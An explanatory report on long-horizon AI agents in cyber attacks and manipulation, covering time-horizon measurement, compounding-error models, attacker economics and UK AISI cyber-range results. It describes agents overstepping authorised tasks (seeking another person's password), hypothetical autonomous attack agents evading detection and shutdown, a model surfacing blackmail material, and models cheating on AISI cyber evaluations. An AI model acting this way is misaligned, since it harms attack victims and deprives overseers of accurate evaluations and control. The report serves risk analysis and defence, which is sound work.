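# Long-Horizon AI Agents in Cyber Attacks and Manipulation, and How They Are Governed

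## What long-horizon agents are and what dual use means

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by using software tools, observing the results and deciding what to do next. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent asked to repair a faulty program can open its files, run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again, for hours if necessary. A long-horizon task needs many steps that depend on earlier ones and would take a skilled person hours or longer. A long-horizon agent can finish such tasks.

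Most uses of these agents are harmless. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes one that spent ten days reproducing a published machine learning result and consulted its human supervisor only about two dozen times. But an agent that can work on a task for ten days could also help someone break into a company's network, or gain a stranger's trust and take their savings.

### Model, scaffold and loop

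A language model alone only produces text. The scaffold, often called the harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent observes its environment, uses its memory to plan and choose an action, carries the action out, and updates its memory before observing again. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task soon produces more than that. Anything the agent will need later must therefore be kept in a file or summary that the scaffold can return to the model.

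*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes three terms that are often confused: "long-horizon" describes the task, "long-context" the model, and "long-term memory" the whole system. With a scaffold that summarises well, a model with a short context window can still complete a long task. The survey also reports that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete more than the model does, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks with a better scaffold. How much each contributes is still unknown. This matters for misuse because anyone with access to a model can write a new scaffold for it, and a test with one scaffold does not show the most that the model can do.

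### How to measure the length of a task

Wang and colleagues measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need to complete it. By this measure, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. A simple task still counts as short if an agent keeps failing and takes fifty actions.

The more common measure is human time. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The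 time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Repeating a short task does not make it a long one either. In METR's example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system cannot be split up this way, because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

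*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it is much easier for a model to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Measured horizons have still grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure.

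### Why a long task is harder than the sum of its steps

Part of the reason is that a small chance of error at each step compounds over many steps. Compounding alone, however, would not make an agent's hundredth step more likely to go wrong than its first.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without an error. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the transcript of earlier turns, at a rate they chose. The more errors the transcript contained, the more new ones the model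 made. Larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it, so the effect is limited to some models.

Real tasks also require agents to do things in the right order. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, lengthening the tasks in stages to see how the agents failed. As the tasks grew, failures of planning and memory came to dominate. In one case, an agent moving a database ran valid commands in a disastrous order, deleting the backup before it had finished transferring the data. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes the difficulty as "sustaining coherent progress", which requires an accurate record of what the agent has done, what it has learned and what remains.

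Long runs can also go wrong abruptly. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour, from which it rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to the context window filling up. Chen and colleagues therefore treat independent, compounding errors as a useful first approximation that does not match the evidence in detail.

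### What lets agents finish longer tasks

One way developers enable agents to finish longer tasks is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. On a long task, a single reward at the end gives little information about which of a hundred actions led to success, so developers increasingly reward intermediate steps or segments as well. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

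Better memory also helps. Scaffolds save notes outside the context window, retrieve them when relevant, and compress finished work into summaries. But a summary can leave out a detail that matters later. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that compression can silently erase safety rules the agent received at the start, because a rule that hasn't come up looks irrelevant until the agent breaks it.

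A scaffold can also divide a job among sub-agents, each with its own context, so that one searches, another writes and a third reviews. This keeps a mistake in one part from spreading to the others. But Chen and colleagues found that dividing a job more finely is not always better, because the guidance passed to each part can stop matching what that part needs.

A long-horizon agent also needs to check its work and recover from mistakes. A model that rereads its own reasoning without outside evidence does not reliably improve it and can make it worse. Models correct their mistakes better when they have external evidence of failure, such as a failed test of new code. Recovery seems to matter a great deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to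 mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

Finally, a developer or user can allow a model more computation. A larger token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task, lets it reason further, try again and check more. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, failed to carry out even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, carried out over a hundred.

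None of these techniques is specific to attacks. The teams of agents in Chen and colleagues' survey draft software requirements, analyse the sentiment of texts and operate optical networks. Some do penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's system with permission to find its weak points.

### Dual use, and three situations to keep apart

Something is dual-use if it is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Security work has always been dual-use, since a program that finds vulnerabilities can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that identify threats and carry out security policies, and notes that the same ability to analyze and plan can automate an entire attack or support new forms of social engineering. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access, information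 or approval that helps an attack. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security company Irregular, argues that a general-purpose model with the right scaffold and ordinary security tools can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team.

"Dual use" is a loose label, though, and it covers situations that differ in who makes the decisions.

A person can carry out an attack with help from an AI system. Uplift is how much more the person can do with the system than without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the US research institute RAND, examined uplift on offensive cyber tasks. Participants generally struggled even with AI assistance, almost never succeeded at the harder challenges, and showed no statistically significant uplift.

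In another, a person sets the goal and leaves the agent to carry out the whole operation, so the person's skill matters much less. In a later study from the same institute, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with humans. They concluded that AI capabilities as of April 2026 make offensive cyber operations much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a person who gains little from advice they cannot follow may still gain a great deal from an agent that does the work for them. The later study also used newer models, which may explain part of the difference.

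The remaining situation, an unsanctioned action, involves no malicious person. It occurs when an agent acts outside the task its operator authorised. For example, an operator might ask an agent to make a report run on time, and the agent might search for someone else's password when it needs one to continue. Refusing service to criminals doesn't prevent this, because the operator's request was innocent. Limiting what the agent can access and monitoring what it does would address the problem directly.

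Real events can fall between these situations. A person may delegate most of an operation but step in for a few decisions, and an agent carrying out a delegated attack may go further than its user wanted. For each piece of evidence, it still helps to ask who chose the target and who chose the methods. A study of uplift cannot show what an unattended agent would do, and a laboratory accident is weak evidence of what criminals can achieve.

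### The stages of an attack and of a manipulation campaign

An attack chain is the sequence of stages from first access to a network to the attacker's final goal. Before the chain begins, the attacker studies what systems the target runs, who works there and what is worth taking. The attacker then gets in, perhaps through a flaw in a program or an employee who gives away a password. The first computer is seldom the final target, so the attacker uses it to learn the layout of the network and gain wider access, while trying to avoid notice. Finally, the attacker copies secrets, locks files for ransom or shuts something down. Researchers can measure how far an agent gets along such a chain in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks.

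A manipulation campaign targets a person's decisions instead of their machines. Manipulators first find people who are likely to respond, such as the lonely, the worried or those with authority over money. They then build trust, which can take weeks of friendly and apparently pointless conversation, and exploit it by asking for a payment, a secret, a vote or a favour. In a romance scam, the request for money comes late, when refusing feels like betraying a friend.

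Cyber intrusion and manipulation both build on earlier steps. An attacker may use a password obtained at one stage to reach the next, and a fraudster may use something a victim confided in the second week to manipulate them in the fifth. Both require patience and a change of approach after a setback, and both can consist of acts that look ordinary individually. Irregular makes this last point about intrusions, which become visible in the pattern of behaviour across time, systems and organisations. An attacker can also combine the two by persuading someone to open a system that the attacker cannot break into.

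Hacking and manipulation give an agent very different feedback. A computer usually accepts or rejects a password at once. A person may stay polite while suspicious, or believe a story without acting on it. Reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check success, so progress in hacking may not bring equally fast progress in manipulation.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

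Much influence is legitimate, so research on manipulation has to define which influence counts as manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful definitions here. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, builds on them.

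In the 2026 version, persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to examine them and say no. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Not all manipulation is deceptive. For example, someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a loan can do so without saying anything untrue.

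Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it forcibly restricts a person's choices, typically with a threat. It is also done openly, while manipulation tends to be hidden. A fraudster might manipulate a victim by flattering them for a month, then turn to coercion by threatening to publish the victim's photographs.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body. They also argue that conversation with an AI system carries risks of its own, because the system can adjust its approach to each reply, a long exchange allows influence in steps too small to notice, and humans cannot review the vast number of conversations.

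Trying to influence someone can do harm through the method or the result. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, because it subverts a person's capacity to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. Rational persuasion can also end badly. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example, good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that they don't know the child is allergic to.

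Manipulation is hard to distinguish from honest persuasion in experiments, because a change of mind looks the same whatever caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift. They call the shift "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments may have produced part of it.

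## The argument that better planning helps attackers

The theoretical case for concern has two parts. First, each step in an intrusion or long fraud depends on earlier ones, so an agent that plans slightly better, or notices its mistakes slightly more often, may finish far more of the operations it begins. Second, long operations have so far needed skilled people, who are scarce, so an agent that could replace them would make many more victims economically worth targeting.

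### Compounding error

Suppose an operation has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The whole operation then succeeds with probability p^n. With 32 steps, that is about 19% if p = 0.95 and about 72% if p = 0.99, so a gain of four percentage points at each step nearly quadruples the chance of success.

Recovering from errors helps even more. If the agent with p = 0.95 can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds about 92% of the time. This agent finishes more often than one that makes a fifth as many mistakes but cannot recover from them.

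Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's measurements. Ord assumed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which roughly fits the model given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier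 mistakes.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Ord has since dropped the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk change, and found that it fell as a task went on for every model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. On this curve, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k, where T is the 50% horizon and k = 1 if the risk is constant. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans is about 0.37.

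The difference is large for long tasks. On a task ten times its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant risk would succeed about 0.1% of the time, and one with k = 0.6 about 6% of the time. A 6% success rate is of little use to an employer, but it might be enough for a thief who can try hundreds of targets. The correction also implies that agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord first thought, and Hamilton argues that even the best systems make some random errors on easy work. Little is known about how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty. This uncertainty matters to an attacker who gets only one chance at a delicate step.

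Agents may not actually become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mix of easy and hard tasks would make the average risk of failure decline over time even if the risk were constant within each task.

The steps also aren't independent, and assuming they are can make the estimate too high or too low. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues described earlier, mistakes already in the transcript led some models to make more, but an administrator's password obtained early can make a dozen later steps easy. In the extreme case, if one hidden factor such as the quality of the target's defences decided all 32 steps together, an agent with p = 0.95 would complete the chain 95% of the time instead of 19%. Retries aren't independent either, because an agent that has misunderstood a network will probably misunderstand it again. The 92% estimate is far too high for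 agents like those listed in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors without human help (as summarised in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*).

Other simplifications make the formula understate an attacker's chances. There may be several ways into a network, and three independent routes that each work 19% of the time give a 48% chance that at least one does. An attacker also doesn't always need to complete every step. If the customer records are available at step 20, the agent with p = 0.95 and no retries gets that far about 36% of the time, and the attacker can sell the records even if the last twelve steps fail.

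The risk of detection also compounds across steps. If each of the 32 steps carries a 2% chance of being caught, even an agent that never makes a mistake has only about a 52% chance of finishing undetected. Retries add exposure. With p = 0.95, one retry allowed per step and a 2% risk on every attempt, the chance is about 47%, and if defenders can raise that risk to 5%, it drops to about 17%. Once an agent is fairly reliable, better detection hurts it more than further gains in planning help it.

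Assuming a fixed risk of detection per step is a simplification, because an intrusion is often visible only in the pattern of its steps. Irregular argues that defenders will catch such patterns only if software vendors, large companies and governments share more information about them. Defenders also have to act on the warnings they get. In the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans, and the company took 76 days to notice the unusual traffic. The detection term hardly matters when a defender is that slow.

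The formula shows why small improvements in reliability can have large effects. It can't give the probability that a real attack will succeed, because nobody knows the values of n and p for a real network or how strongly the steps depend on one another.

### Skilled labour as a limit on attacks

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that vulnerable targets are plentiful and that the supply of skilled attackers limits the number of cyberattacks. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. Many such firms, which Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", escape attack because they aren't worth a skilled person's time. Murphy and Stone think more of them will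 be attacked as agents get cheaper.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, define the value of an attack as the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. Software with 10,000 users is usually easier to attack than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular products. They have also had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring attacks to a few. For example, they send crude fraudulent emails to millions of people but carefully researched ones only to a few executives, because the research takes hours.

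Cheap labour can make more targets profitable. As an invented example, suppose that breaking into a small firm would earn $3,000 on average and takes a specialist two weeks, at a cost of $10,000. Nobody would bother, because the attack would lose money. If an agent can make the attempt for $100 and succeeds one time in ten, each attempt earns $300 on average, for a profit of $200. The firm is now a target even though the agent is far worse at the job than the specialist. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about errors. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that wasn't there, the attacker loses about 10% of the value, while a defender who misses 10% of intrusions is in much worse trouble.

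Carlini and colleagues also tested whether a model could make each victim more profitable. They used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and a little under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. Without human help, a model also found material suitable for blackmail, including evidence of an executive's affair with another employee. But the conventional scan cost $1.50 and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so whether the attack was profitable depended on what a password was worth. The researchers expected falling prices to make it profitable. The experiment started with emails that had already been obtained, so it did not test how hard it is to break in.

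Scams have the same structure. Criminal compounds employ large staffs to win victims' trust over weeks of conversation, and a fraudster who pays for that labor has to drop anyone who seems doubtful or poor. An agent can keep talking to them at little cost. Failure also sets the attacker back less than in an intrusion, because a victim who becomes suspicious ends one conversation and usually doesn't warn the agent's other targets. Fraudsters have had to choose between pursuing more victims and spending more time on each, and agents would let them do both.

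Murphy and Stone also expect that people without technical training could attempt attacks, and that investigators would lose some of the clues that identify culprits, such as working hours and reused code. Attackers who feared arrest might then take more risks. Agents could have these effects without outperforming experts. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an agent needs to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to an attacker.

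### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the fullest account of where this could lead. Ee, Rosen and colleagues use the term in the title, shortened to HACCAs, for systems that could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. To qualify, a system must at least be able to carry out an operation that would occupy ten experienced hackers for several months on a budget of up to $1 million, which is about the level of a sophisticated criminal gang. No such system existed when they wrote the report.

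Besides breaking into systems, a HACCA would have to set up the computers it runs on, coordinate its many copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defenders responded. Human operators could do some of this, but each intervention would give investigators another way to trace them. Ee and colleagues also consider what happens if the operators lose control because the agent pursues the wrong goal, an enemy hijacks it, or many agents interact in ways nobody foresaw. A HACCA that could pay for its own computing might then continue as an independent attacker. They regard this as more speculative than deliberate misuse, and unlikely with early systems.

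Their forecast estimates when AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month, about 192 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on METR's software tasks. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach one working month in late 2028. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, measured a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes on cyber tasks, probably in mid-2025. If that horizon doubled every eight months, it would reach the same level in the second quarter of 2030.

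The second date already looks too late, because the newsletter Resilient Cyber later reported the institute's finding that autonomous cyber capability was doubling every 4.7 months. From the same starting point and at that pace, capability would reach one month in the spring of 2028.

Ee and colleagues rightly call their calculation a suggestive sketch. GPT-5.2's horizon fell to 55 minutes when 80% reliability was required, and some steps in an attack allow only one try. The whole system would not be ready until the last of its required abilities had developed, and neither set of tasks measures long-term secrecy or adaptation to a live opponent. However, if attempts cost little money, a system could be dangerous well before it was reliable. Many damaging attacks also take much less than a month. According to industry figures in the report, the average time from entry to ransomware is about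 four days.

Most of their recommendations concern defence. Governments should track the relevant capabilities, share information about incidents, fund defensive research and strengthen poorly resourced services such as utilities and hospitals. They should also work with industry to control access to powerful models, computing and finance, so that an agent cannot easily get what it needs. Because the authors expect states to build HACCAs too, they also call for research into keeping such systems under control, legal limits on their targets and senior approval for high-risk operations. The advice to strengthen poorly resourced services is the easiest to defend, since it would help even if HACCAs were never built.

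### The case that the bottlenecks lie elsewhere

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to spread gradually through society, as electricity and the internet did. They argue that the main defences against misuse should be placed where attacks reach their targets. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. An email filter, a browser that blocks malicious sites and a trained employee can all stop the phishing attempt, whoever wrote it. Such defences have developed over decades against human attackers. On this view, they should be strengthened as attackers improve, but there is no reason to expect them to collapse.

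Others have identified specific obstacles that better planning does not remove, including access. *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, published by the security consultancy TrustedSec after Anthropic's Mythos model showed great skill at finding software flaws, argues that most organisations still have more to fear from stolen passwords, phishing and known vulnerabilities. Attackers who can already get in by these means gain little from a new way of breaking in.

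Infrastructure is another obstacle. Ee and colleagues estimate that the first HACCA might need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips. They cite tests in which agents could operate cloud services but failed completely at the identity checks required to open an account. A large model is also hard to hide inside a victim's network, because its files are about 100,000 times larger than ordinary malware.

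Turning access into money is also a problem for attackers. The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but Murphy and Stone note that victims paid only about $250,000. One case proves little, especially since the attackers' motive remains unclear and a security researcher cut the attack short. Criminals who do get paid must still launder the money. Victims' attention is also limited. They have to read a message, believe it and act on it, and people who receive ten skilful approaches a week may learn to distrust them all.

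Defenders can use the same tools on their own systems before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Google, which added language models to its software for finding flaws in open-source programs. Murphy and Stone describe an analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of why this could matter in the long run. When both sides search only a little, extra searching favours the attacker, who can exploit any flaw the defender has missed. But a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough could find them all. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, adds that AI is good at detection but poor at the deception that covert operations depend on. If so, longer operations favour defenders, because each extra step gives them another chance to notice the attack.

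The objection to this concern is persuasive for a company with a strong security team, but weaker for the firms Murphy and Stone describe, because a defence only helps companies that have installed it. In September the security expert Bruce Schneier judged that AI vulnerability-finding was helping defenders more than attackers, and pointed to the unprecedented number of fixes that software companies were releasing (Schneier on Security, 2026). He also warned that AI can work backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs, so attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as the update appears. Organisations that take a month to update their systems are therefore in much more danger than those that update the same day.

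Agents could ease some of these bottlenecks. Phishing and using stolen passwords take labour, which agents can supply. An agent could also make it easier to collect money by working out what each victim would pay most to keep private. The need to launder money and pass identity checks looks more durable, because banks and other institutions can tighten their rules.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Lohn doubts that declaring a winner is very useful and thinks it is better to ask how AI shifts the balance.

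### Observations that would tell the views apart

Much of what will make the news fits both views, because both predict more attempted attacks and more discovered flaws, at least for a while. A rise in either is therefore weak evidence for one view over the other.

How attackers got in will not show whether labour was their main limit, since an agent can use a stolen password as easily as a person can. Their choice of victims should be more informative. If labour was the main limit, attackers will start running long, tailored operations against small firms, obscure software and people with modest savings, and small groups will run many of these at once. Criminal income should also rise faster than the number of criminals. If the limits lie elsewhere, attempts should multiply while completed thefts and criminal income stay roughly flat.

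Schneier expects the number of known vulnerabilities to keep rising as AI gets better at finding them, and then to fall as fewer are left to find. A sustained fall in known vulnerabilities in well-maintained software would support the defenders' case about that software. It would not show that organisations that are slow to install updates were any safer, unless they also began installing them faster.

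Tests on simulated networks are much stronger evidence that better planning helps attackers when the agent completes a long chain of steps while defenders try to stop it, because an agent that nobody is watching faces no risk of detection. For scams, the figure to watch is the cost of each successful fraud, because cheap conversation will make little difference if victims still refuse to send the money or banks still block the payment.

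## Tests of agents attacking simulated networks

Much of the public evidence on how well agents attack networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release. AISI uses a suite of self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting the flaw in a single web application, and cyber ranges, where a model has to take over a whole simulated network without human help.

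### The cyber time horizon

AISI estimates time horizons from the self-contained problems, using much the same method as METR and a success threshold of 80%. It timed cyber experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models of each period to get a doubling time.

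AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, far below the 100 million it allows on its ranges, which makes models look weaker than they are. It keeps the cap because the results can show a trend only if old and new models work under the same conditions. Without the cap, recent models also succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But the cap may also distort the trend, since a later AISI study found that raising such caps changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

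In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in one year and 8 in two, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9 and 34. After two years at the faster rate, a government that had planned on the November estimate would face agents with horizons more than four times as long as it expected.

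Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI cannot say by how much, because its suite has too few hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and all six once AISI removed the token cap.

Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at 4.7 months each. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5. This comparison overstates the jump between the models, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time and perfect scores on six tasks do not establish an eight-hour horizon, but the gap between six months and 23 is still large.

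The 4.7-month figure looks fairly solid. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the earlier models is left out, and AISI calculates from METR's data that horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. The figure is weakest at the top of the scale, where AISI has timed few human experts. AISI says it's unclear whether the two newest models began a faster trend or were an isolated break, and it does not treat the curve as a forecast.

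### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A model that can solve each problem separately may still fail to combine the solutions into an attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", tests this with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must gain full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

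*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computation a model could use added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model, though each equal gain costs more than the last.

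No model completed either range until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with the industrial equipment.

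AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 AISI first published. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) highlights AISI's suggestion that skill at cyber attack may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, developers will find it hard to build a model that excels at long software projects but is poor at intrusion.

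Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap so much that the newer version's better score on The Last Ones could be luck. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the older version never finished, is better evidence of improvement.

The results can also be used to check the formula for compounding error. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need about 96.3% reliability per step to finish 3 times in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10. But an agent with 96.3% reliability would complete only about 18 steps on average before its first failure, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. With so few attempts, the difference may be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if most failures occurred at a few hard steps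 late in the chain. In that case, a model's completion rate could rise abruptly once it learned to get past one or two of those steps.

Some recorded successes may also overstate the models' hacking skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

By spring 2026, one model was finishing a 32-step attack on a simulated network in more than half its attempts. Only months earlier, according to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report had stated that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans, which was a fair description of the agents it had evidence on. The report also stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. Success on a simulated network cannot refute that claim, because it concerns real incidents.

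### Zero Energy

The Last Ones soon became too easy for the best models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AISI's July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation. By then, AISI had begun building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators have a dedicated machine for sensitive work, and security software protects the computers. AISI did not plant a weak route for models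 to find, as it had in earlier ranges.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes tests in which models had no passwords and were given a single goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems. The two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had a twelfth run cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed that. Twelve successes in 12 runs is good evidence of reliability, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate begins at about 74%.

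GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) described the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building one and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

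How the models succeeded may matter more than how fast. They formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, tested them with experiments, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The agents found routes that the network's designers and reviewers had not put there, whereas an agent that can only apply known techniques gets stuck when a network has no known weakness.

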